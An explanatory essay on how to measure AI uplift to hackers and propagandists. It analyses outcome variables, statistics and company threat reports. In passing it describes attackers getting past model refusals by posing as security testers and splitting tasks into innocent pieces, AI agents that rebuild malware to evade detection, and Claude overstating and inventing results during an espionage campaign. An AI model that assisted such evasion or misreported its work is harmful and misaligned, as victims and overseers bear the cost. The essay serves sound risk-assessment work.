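# Choosing the outcome variable when claiming AI gives attackers little uplift

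## What does it mean to say that AI gives attackers little uplift?

AI systems that write, program and answer technical questions can help people who want to do harm. Companies, governments and academics have tried to measure how much help, usually called uplift, these systems give propagandists, hackers and would-be makers of biological or chemical weapons. The results influence decisions about which AI models to release and with what safeguards, and several of the best-known results show little uplift.

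Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) studied how government-backed hackers and covert propagandists used Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Google's analysts examined these users' prompts and concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

It is hard to agree or disagree with that sentence, because it leaves open what would count as changing the game. The analysts were looking for new kinds of attack and found none. In the same summary they wrote that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume", and that it helps less skilled ones build tools sooner. So the answer was no on novelty and yes on speed and volume, and the overall verdict went with novelty. The journalist Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*, put both halves into the headline.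 The analysts also had no matching set of hackers working without Gemini, so "faster" comes with no number, and the reader has to guess whether it means faster than with a search engine or faster than with a rival chatbot. (The facts have moved on as well: by November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) was reporting novel AI-enabled malware in live operations.)

### A difference between two situations

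Uplift is the change in what an attacker can do, or in the harm done, because AI was available. Measuring it requires comparing what happens with AI to what happens without it, but only one of these occurs for a given attacker. A log of a hacker's chats with an AI model, for example, is evidence about the situation with AI. Researchers need another source, such as an experiment, past attacks or an expert's guess, to estimate what the same hacker would have achieved without it.

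Researchers define uplift differently. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) defines it as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, compared with public tools alone. Other uses differ more. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has used the word for any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for the change from one version of a model to the next.

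Some researchers would rather drop the word "uplift" because it presupposes that AI helps. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 people who have experience running such studies, calls "human uplift study" a misnomer for that reason. The objection is fair, but the word is established, and it does little harm as long as readers remember that uplift can be zero or negative.

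### Five choices behind any figure

An uplift figure is meaningful only if researchers first specify five things: who the attacker is, which AI the attacker has and how they use it, what the baseline is, which outcome variable to measure, and how much time to allow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a fill-in-the-blanks sentence covering roughly the same five items, and warns that a claim that doesn't fit it usually overreaches.

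The attackers in Gupta and colleagues' chemical scenarios were volunteers who had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in the field, while the attackers Google studied were government-backed professionals, so a finding about one group is weak evidence about the other.

"The AI" also leaves open how people use the model, how much practice they have had, and which version they use. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between people who plan with the model from the start and people who use it to improve an existing plan, which yields two uplift figures for one model. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected complete newcomers to AI to gain little, but thought they might do well after six months of practice. Another, while preparing a hacking study, noticed that the model refused many more requests after an update.

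The baseline is the situation without the AI in question. In the Amazon study, it was internet access through a traditional search engine. Which baseline to use is a separate dispute, but an uplift figure has no definite meaning unless its baseline is stated.

A study's time limit is easy to overlook, but it can change how much uplift the study finds. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' published accounts of their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day for the task or a week. Suppose a job takes ten weeks without AI and six weeks with it. With the same people and the same AI, a study that stops after five weeks records no successes in either group, and one that stops after eight weeks records successes only in the group with AI. In a study that runs for twelve weeks, everyone succeeds and AI appears to make no difference.

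That leaves the outcome variable, the quantity a study measures to decide whether AI made a difference. Six of them come up again and again:

- Reach: how many people see a piece of content.
- Engagement: how many people react to it, for instance by liking, sharing or replying.
- Operator cost: the money, labour and skill an attacker spends per attempt or per result.
- Speed: how long a task, or a whole operation, takes.
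- Novelty: whether attackers do something that nobody has done before.
- Success rate: the share of attempts, or of participants in a study, that reach a defined end goal.

### How an experiment expresses the difference

The most direct way to learn what people can do without AI is to test them without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that gets the AI or a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so a gap between their results comes from the AI or from chance. This method works less neatly here than in a drug trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, points out that control participants can often use a commercial AI system after hours. If they do, the gap between the groups' results shrinks and uplift looks smaller than it is.

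Suppose 200 volunteers attempt a task, 100 with AI and 100 in a control group without it. Forty people in the AI group succeed, compared with 20 in the control group. There are three common ways to report that result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage-point difference | 40% − 20% | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 40% ÷ 20% | 2 |
| Odds ratio | (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 2.67 |

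The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.) Odds are successes divided by failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. When AI helps, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio. The difference is slight if successes are rare and considerable if they are common. If 60 of 100 people succeeded without AI and 80 of 100 succeeded with it, the odds ratio would be 2.67 but the risk ratio would be only 1.33. Reading "an odds ratio of 2.67" as "2.67 times as likely to succeed" would therefore overstate the uplift.

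Twenty points is also only an estimate. A confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and here the usual 95% interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. With ten people in each group, and two and four successes, the estimate would still be 20 points, but the interval would stretch from roughly −19 to +59. Data like that fit an AI that gets in the way and an AI that transforms the task. (The chance that a study of a given size detects a real effect is its statistical power, which matters most when a study finds no difference.)

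Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure. They argue that it allows comparison across quite different tasks because it has no units. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has made an incapable person capable. But ratios are less comparable than they claim, because a ratio of grades, unlike a ratio of success rates, depends on how the scale is numbered. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade the accuracy of attack plans on an 11-point scale. If the average grade rises from 2 to 4 on a scale that starts at 0, the ratio is 2. If the same scale starts at 1, the grades become 3 and 5, and the ratio is 1.67. Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of nine earlier evaluations, with ratios from 0.94, for the viability of plans, to 2.5, for a task score. It is unclear what anyone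 could learn from ranking those ratios.

### From success rate to harm

Success rates suit experiments, but harm is what people are worried about. A simple model connects the two:

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate per attempt × harm per success

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions. Risk analysts in other industries have long used products of this kind. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply one to AI misuse, calculating the number of attempts as the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes.

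An attacker who makes 10 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, will succeed 0.5 times on average. If AI reduces the effort per attempt enough that the attacker makes 40, each still with a 5% chance, the average rises to 2. If each success does as much harm as before, expected harm quadruples even though the success rate is unchanged. A study that measured only the success rate would correctly report no uplift in that rate, but would miss the increase in expected harm. For attacks where a single success would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one success may matter more than the average number. In this example, that chance rises from 40% to 87% if the attempts are independent.

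*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses separate terms for these effects. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, and volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks. In the example, efficacy uplift is 1 and volume uplift is 4. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in several of them can greatly increase expected harm. If AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per success by 50% each, expected harm would grow about fivefold. Four studies that each measured one of these factors could all accurately report a modest effect.

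The success rate can even fall while harm rises. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models AI-assisted hacking in which AI draws less-skilled newcomers into the most demanding kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail. In the example, newcomers might add 30 attempts with a 2% chance of success to the original 10 attempts at 5%. Expected successes would rise from 0.5 to 1.1, but the success rate over all 40 attempts would drop to 2.75%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that attackers had become less capable.

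The share of real uplift that comes from attack volume is much less certain than the arithmetic. Murray and colleagues studied nine hacking scenarios and found that no single factor drove the increase in all of them, and that attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. They call their results illustrative. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. The multiplication also assumes that the other factors stay constant, but defenders who face four times as many attacks may start to block a larger share of them. The model is more useful for identifying what a study left out than for forecasting damage.

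### Which term each outcome variable captures

Success rate is only the middle term of the model. Operator cost and speed mainly affect the number of attempts. In the example above, an attacker with $10,000 can afford 10 attempts at $1,000 each, or 40 at $250 each. Attackers might instead keep the savings, or spend them on more careful attempts, which would show up in the success rate. So a fall in cost shows what attackers could now do, but researchers still have to find out how they used the savings.

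Reach and engagement are measures from the study of influence operations, which are covert, organised efforts to sway public opinion or political decisions. If each person who sees a post is treated as one attempt at persuasion, then reach is the number of attempts. Engagement is at best a hint about the success rate, since it counts an angry reply from an opponent the same as an approving one from a convert.

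Expected harm has no term for novelty. A new technique increases expected harm if defenders can't stop it, which raises the success rate, or if it lets attackers reach richer targets, which raises the harm per success. Using an old technique four times as often also increases expected harm. So AI could fall short of a "game-changer" on Google's test and still let attackers do more damage.

None of the six directly measures harm per success. Researchers who want this figure mostly have to ask for estimates. Gupta and colleagues had experts judge how likely each plan was to cause mass casualties, and Murray and colleagues worked with estimates of economic damage in dollars.

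### Outcomes that make uplift look large

The choice of outcome can also exaggerate uplift. Suppose AI writes a fraudulent email in one minute, and a person needs an hour. Uplift is sixtyfold if the outcome is the speed of that step, but if the whole operation takes 100 hours without AI, AI shortens it by less than 1%. Ratios can also exaggerate uplift when the starting rate is tiny. A rise from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 5 is a fivefold increase, but a gain of only 0.04 percentage points. Judging whether that gain matters requires the model above.

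In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues rated the quality of the model's instructions and found expert-level output across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. When they compared participants' plans with what people managed using public tools alone, they confirmed a material gain only in the radiological domain. The instruction rating cannot measure uplift because it compares the model's output with an expert teacher's, not with what people can do without the model.

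A well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". The paper's examples of bad practice include a study that collects eight outcome measures and publishes only the two that showed an effect. A company that wanted to reassure people could instead publish only the six that did not. Researchers usually guard against this by naming the main outcome before collecting any data. That outcome need not be a single pass-or-fail test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against reducing uplift to one yes-or-no inference, partly because watching how volunteers worked with the AI was so informative.

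## What do AI companies measure when they report little gain for hackers?

Volunteers in an experiment are stand-ins for attackers. Evidence about actual hackers comes largely from threat reports, in which a company describes misuse it found and stopped on its own services. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, all publish such reports.

AI companies rely mostly on conversation logs. Investigators pick out suspicious accounts, read the users' prompts and the model's answers, ban the accounts, and then judge how much the model helped. For its January 2025 study, Google Threat Intelligence Group started with government-backed groups it was already tracking, used technical signals to match them to Gemini accounts, and had analysts and language models review the prompts. It found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini.

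Judging the help is the hard step, because investigators see the conversation but often don't see the attack. If a hacker gets help with a script and then leaves, the log looks the same whether they go on to break into a ministry or give up. So each company has to pick an outcome it can judge from what it sees, and the three have picked different ones.

### Google looked for new techniques

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers used Gemini mostly for routine work. Chinese groups used it much as an IT administrator would, to fix problems and automate chores. APT42, an Iranian group, drafted phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or other access) and read up on publicly known software flaws. Russian groups used Gemini little, and one of their uses was rewriting existing malware in another programming language. Google saw gains in speed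 and volume but no new kind of attack, so it concluded that AI was not yet a game-changer.

The analysts also compared AI, in skilled hands, to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that package known attack techniques for reuse. That comparison is hard to reconcile with their verdict, because attackers use such toolkits to save labour, and a toolkit can save much labour without containing any new ideas.

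A test of novelty favours firsts, and Google's later reports record a series of them. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs, and declared a new phase of misuse. Sandra Joyce, who heads the group, was a little more cautious in a separate post, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. A tool can evidently be essential to attackers and still fail a test of novelty. By February 2026 the group was calling language models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers' technical research, targeting and phishing, yet the same report found no breakthrough capabilities among those hackers, according to Bansal's summary in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

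In May 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), written by a member of Google's team, reported a first that was harder to dismiss. The team said it had caught a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists.

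Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, followed in September. Press coverage focused on who was gaining. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that both criminals and state hackers were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up attacks. Woollacott (2026) reported in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that Google's researchers were now willing to assume that every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If they are right, investigators can no longer use present-day hackers without AI as a baseline, and would have to compare today's hackers with those of a few years ago, when much else was different too.

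On November 16, 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google named exploit_agent. The system watches widely used software for security updates, infers what flaw an update fixes, and writes and launches an attack, with no person involved. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), published in The Hill, reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, nonetheless said such attacks use no "groundbreaking methods" and instead exploit unfixed flaws with much greater speed and scale.

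An attack without a human attacker at the keyboard might still not count as a game-changer by the standard of January 2025, because the methods are old. But Google called it a critical inflection point. In effect, Google had changed its outcome variable from what kind of attack AI makes possible to how little human effort an attack needs. The new variable has problems too. Mancini reported that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, while Otto described an operation with no human at any stage. Mancini may have been describing a general threat level and Otto a single operation, but their accounts leave it unclear how autonomous these attacks are.

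The November report also included something closer to a measurement, Google's count of zero-days that attackers exploited. Otto gives an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August 2026. This is a before-and-after comparison, which the January 2025 study lacked, and it doesn't depend on whose AI the attackers used. But August is only one month, and the count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Defenders may also have become better at noticing zero-day attacks, perhaps with AI of their own.

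The raw number of exploits is a worse measure of attackers' capability. The makers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, fixed two flaws on October 21, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google judged most of them nonfunctional and probably AI-generated, so counting them all would have greatly overstated the gain in capability.

### OpenAI asked what was already public

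OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes three hacking cases, involving a Russian-speaking malware developer, a cluster of Korean-language accounts, and a group of Chinese-language phishing operators. In the first case, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the users anything they "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources".

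This is a better test than novelty in one respect, because it includes a baseline of what the hackers could have had without ChatGPT. However, it considers only whether the information was available, which is an easy standard to meet. Most of what a law firm tells its clients is also available in a public library. People pay the firm because finding the right passage, understanding it and applying it to their own case takes time and skill. A hacker who uses a chatbot saves the same kind of effort.

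OpenAI's investigators wrote that the phishing operators mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows", and listed the likely benefits: fewer language errors, faster routine code, and quicker adjustments when something failed. They did not quantify these benefits. An operator who can write a convincing email in a language they don't speak may reach targets they couldn't before, and whether that gain is "incremental" depends on how many such targets there are.

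OpenAI also used slightly different tests in different cases. For the Russian-speaking developer, it asked whether public sources could have supplied the same capabilities and directions. For the phishing operators, it asked whether the model had enabled anything "beyond well-documented public techniques". These tests differ because a textbook may document a technique thoroughly even if nobody has published a working program that applies it to a particular system. Much of the help these users wanted was with writing and debugging such programs.

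The attackers usually didn't ask for malware outright. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking developer asked for pieces of code that are harmless on their own, and OpenAI believes he or she then assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a grey zone. Their impact is very hard to judge because an honest programmer could make the same ones.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could see little of what happened next. In the Russian-speaking developer's case, it wrote that it could not independently verify any activity off its platform. The phishing operators had also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, to automate mass phishing, from finding targets to writing each one a tailored message. OpenAI could not establish whether they went ahead. If they did, OpenAI's finding about its own models would still be accurate, but the biggest gain in the case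 would have come from another company's model.

### Anthropic estimated how much of the work AI did

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a case that seemed very different from incremental efficiency. In September 2025, Anthropic found a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

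The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own and handed them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

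The campaign's success rate looks modest, at about one target in six if "a handful" means five. Its techniques don't look very novel either, since the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic judged the campaign by the share of work that AI did and called the result unprecedented. All three descriptions are fair, but each on its own would give a reader a very different idea of how much AI had helped.

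Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pattern of activity. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which is faster than anyone could type. A lot of data also went into the model while relatively little text came out, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a person. This is good evidence that nobody was directing each command, but it isn't enough on its own to calculate a percentage.

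The human share of the work depends on what is counted, and Anthropic's wording varies between "tactical operations", "tactical work" and "total effort". In one of the report's two example timelines, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the short times go together and the long times go together, people account for only 3 to 5% of the hours, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. The human share would probably be even smaller if commands were counted, but much larger if skilled decisions were, because people picked the targets, designed the software and approved the break-ins.

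Hackers also routinely automated a large share of their work long before language models. GTG-1002's toolkit included password crackers, programs that make huge numbers of guesses unattended. If each guess counts as an operation, a hacker using one twenty years ago had automated nearly all of the work. The share of work that AI does therefore describes only the situation with AI, while uplift depends on who or what would have done that work otherwise.

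Suppose an operation takes 100 units of work, of which AI does 90 and people do 10. If people would have had to do all 100 by hand, AI cuts human labour tenfold. If ordinary software would have done half of AI's 90 units anyway, people would have had to do 55 without AI, and AI cuts their labour 5.5-fold. If AI's share is 80%, the reductions are fivefold and threefold, so the estimate varies widely even within the range of 80 to 90%. These savings are still large, but they are much less certain than the headline figure.

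Some of the AI's work was also worthless. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. Worthless work like this raises AI's share of the activity while adding to the human workload.

So the figure is weak evidence about harm, but fairly strong evidence that intrusions took less of the attackers' time. If a few people could run intrusions against some 30 organisations by checking in for minutes at a time, they could probably have attempted more. Neither Google's question about new techniques nor OpenAI's question about public information would have shown this reduction in time.

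### Speed, scale and depth

By September 2026 Anthropic was assessing uplift more broadly. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as AI's boost to capability, or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and assesses it by speed, scale and depth.

Speed is how quickly an operation runs, and scale is how many targets or how much data it covers. Depth is less clearly defined. Anthropic describes attackers working across a "deeper surface area" and gaining depth of knowledge, so the term seems to cover both how far they get into a victim's systems and how much expertise they can call on. In the previous section's model of expected harm, speed and scale mostly affect the number of attempts, while depth affects the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it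 does.

Two of the cases show how the scheme works. In the first, Anthropic found several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters using Claude. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The second involves a lone French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist ran the campaign using AI services, which they accessed with keys stolen from paying customers.

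| | ShinyHunters affiliates | Lone hacktivist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | From one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | Wrote and debugged an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in a single session |
| Scale | Took data belonging to about 200 organisations through one software supplier | 42 targets, pursued by one person |
| Depth | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records | Internal access to at least 14 of the 42, and an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of stolen data |

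Readers learn far more about the attacks from this than they would from a verdict on novelty. But Anthropic defines uplift as a difference, and every entry in the table describes what happened with AI. The company relies on its investigators' judgement for what would have happened without it. They wrote that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators.

That is easy to believe of the hacktivist, who broke into at least 14 organisations, built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of personal data. Few people could have done all of that alone in the same time.

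The ShinyHunters case is harder to interpret. The collective was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that this sort of crime existed before AI. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used TruffleHog, an existing program made for the purpose, to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. AI may have helped to build and run the system around TruffleHog. To separate AI's contribution from the rest, investigators would want the same affiliates' record from before they adopted Claude, such as victims per month and hours from first access to theft.

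A Russian espionage operation in the same report shows why speed deserves its own entry. Spies have long replaced their custom malware once security products detected it. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents monitor for detection, then alter and rebuild the malware until it went undetected again. If this familiar cycle runs fast enough, detection no longer sets the attacker back much, and Anthropic argues that the burden then falls on defenders. The company adds "at least in theory", and that caution is appropriate because it gives no figures for how long each rebuild took or how often it worked.

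Anthropic also applied the novelty test and found, consistent with Google's position in January 2025, that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. But the hacktivist exploited an undocumented flaw, and a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic regards these as familiar kinds of attack on newly found flaws, but Google had presented a criminal's AI-assisted zero-day as a milestone in May. Whether AI has produced "something new" therefore depends on whether the test requires a new flaw or an entirely new method of attack, and a company can honestly give either answer.

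Anthropic also retreats somewhat from autonomy, the measure that made GTG-1002 famous. It now calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and notes that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. It says autonomy reduces the labour and skill each campaign needs while leaving the potential payoff about the same, so targets once too minor to bother with become worth attacking. Defenders could check for this by tracking whether attacks on small organisations increase. Measuring the novelty of a technique or AI's share of the work would not reveal such an increase.

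### What the companies cannot see

Each company sees its own service best, but attackers don't limit themselves to one. OpenAI reported that the people it bans increasingly use several models. Google's exploit_agent, according to Otto, combined leading commercial models with others running on machines the attackers controlled. Suppose an attacker uses one company's model to research a target, another's to write the phishing email and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for the malware. Each company could truthfully report from its logs that its model contributed little, but no report would cover the whole attack.

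Other blind spots also make attackers' gains from AI look smaller than they are. An investigation that starts from known groups will miss unknown ones. Banning an account may also stop an operation early, so the recorded harm understates what the attackers could have achieved.

Selection can also make the gain look larger than it is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They are good evidence that a lone hacktivist can now do a great deal of damage, but they don't show how much the average hacker gains. A reader who took 14 break-ins from 42 targets as a typical success rate would be badly misled.

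When a company changes what it examines, its findings can also change even if attackers' behavior hasn't. Google's January 2025 study covered the Gemini app, while Google describes its September 2026 report as covering "Gemini and other non-Google tools". That wider scope must explain some of the shift from "not yet the game-changer" to "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". It probably doesn't explain most of it, given the attacks Google has since documented, but the reports alone aren't enough to determine how much.

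A firm that sells a chatbot has a reason to find that the chatbot gave hackers nothing special, and both the Google study and the OpenAI report credit the models' safeguards and refusals. The same firms sell AI for defence, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Mancini notes that Google presented its own AI security products alongside the November warning, and Hultquist urged defenders to adopt AI agents or risk falling behind. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by recommending AI to security teams and arguing that the abilities attackers abuse are also crucial for defence. None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding, but a reader can't correct for bias by assuming that companies always understate the risk or always overstate it.

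Independent checks would help more than guesses about motive, and the two Anthropic reports differ in how much checking they allow. The GTG-1002 report contains no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations could compare with their own records. The September 2026 report includes such traces for several cases, so outsiders can confirm that an attack took place and perhaps find further victims. They still can't check how much of the work Claude did, because that evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

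## Does low reach show that AI adds little to covert propaganda?

AI companies' threat reports cover propagandists as well as hackers. For influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic both use how far the content spreads as the outcome variable. Most of the AI-written propaganda they found in 2026 spread poorly, which is good evidence that few people read it but much weaker evidence that AI did little for the people who made it.

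### The Breakout Scale

Both companies take their scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for investigators who study influence operations while they are still running. Operators start by planting content, for instance in a Facebook group for one candidate's supporters. Nimmo calls it a breakout when real users carry that content into a new community. An operation's category depends on where its content has spread, and can rise or fall over time.

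| Category | Where the content gets to | One of Nimmo's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose accounts reacted only to each other |
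| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the mainstream press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media | Tweets by two Russian troll accounts in a Los Angeles Times story |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians who repeat the message | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or any call for violence | The 2016 leak of stolen Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

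Propagandists ultimately want to change what people believe or do. Measuring that would take opinion polls before, during and after a campaign, but investigators usually find an operation when it is already under way. They also rarely know what its operators wanted, and they can't separate its influence from everything else that shapes opinion on a subject like the Hong Kong protests. The spread of a post, however, is visible from the start, and other researchers can check it.

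Nimmo also had reasons not to simply add up views. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, between 2015 and 2017. That figure left out the agency's activity on every other platform, made no allowance for fake accounts, and didn't show how often anyone saw a post.

The case for using spread is that propaganda can't change a community's mind if it never reaches that community. So a low category is a reason to doubt that an operation had much impact, but an operation can get a high category without having much impact. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up and nobody was harmed. He argues that an investigator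 who had spotted the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

The scale doesn't refer to AI. Nimmo published it two years before ChatGPT came out, and it works just as well for a conspiracy theory typed by hand. Its categories describe how far an operation got, without separating AI's contribution from everything else that contributed.

### How OpenAI applies it

By early 2025 Nimmo was an investigator at OpenAI, which often ends its case studies with a Breakout rating. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes an operation it calls "Fish Food". OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user once generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet, posted by an account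 with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. The least-viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57, so OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. It placed the operation at the top of Category Three.

In "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia generated posts and long articles about African politics. The operation did badly on Facebook, where one of its pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. But African news websites ran its articles, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. Because of those placements, OpenAI rated "No Bell" at the low end of Category Four. It gave the same rating to "Trolling Stone", a campaign in Argentina defending an alleged Russian cult leader. That campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional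 news outlets published its articles.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to make comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. The operators posted them on X, but hardly anyone reacted, and OpenAI put the operation in Category One, the lowest rating of the year so far.

These categories don't rank operations by the size of their audience. A single "Fish Food" tweet may well have reached more people than everything "Trolling Stone" posted on Facebook, yet "Fish Food" is in the lower category because no mainstream outlet picked it up. An investigator who measured engagement on social media would rank "Fish Food" higher.

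### What the six tweets leave open

OpenAI's explanation of the "Fish Food" numbers is probably right but incomplete. The top tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, and its account had about 730 times as many followers. The remaining factor of about 3.6 might come from wording, timing, reposts or luck, but two tweets are too few to tell.

But ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so the use of AI can't explain why one did better than another. Nor can comparing them show how well any of them would have done without AI.

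Measuring how much AI added to the tweets' reach would require comparing them with tweets on the same subject that a person wrote without AI, posted by the same accounts at similar times. If the human-written tweets had also drawn 150,000 and 57 views, AI would have added nothing to the reach of each post. If they had drawn 75,000 and 28, AI would have doubled it. OpenAI's data fit both cases, and in both, follower counts would explain most of the gap between the accounts.

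OpenAI claims only that AI-generated content "on its own" doesn't appear to have been decisive. This doesn't show that AI adds little, since it could help a great deal without being decisive. Follower counts also depend partly on content, because people follow accounts that post things they want to read.

Reach per post also leaves out the number of posts. An operator who gets seven usable tweets from one prompt can keep more accounts active, in more languages. More posts may not bring proportionally more readers, though. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between content volume and reach as complex and nonlinear. Followers who see four times as many posts from an account may scroll past most of them.

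### Little impact and little help are different findings

In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation in which a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite news for about 70 fake news sites. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly any real people seem to have noticed. Anthropic rated it Category Two. Few advertising agencies could have produced that much text in that many languages by hand, so AI probably helped this one a great deal, even though the operation achieved very little.

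The second operation ran through Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts and posts, and the station broadcast the content daily. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. But according to the investigators Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created the station in 2017, so it would presumably have had most of its listeners without Claude. If the two ratings were read as measures of uplift, they would imply that AI helped the radio station more than the advertising agency, when the opposite is probably true.

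Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, similarly reports in *Cheap Tricks* that AI has helped these operations produce content faster and at a larger scale, but that the content remains crude.

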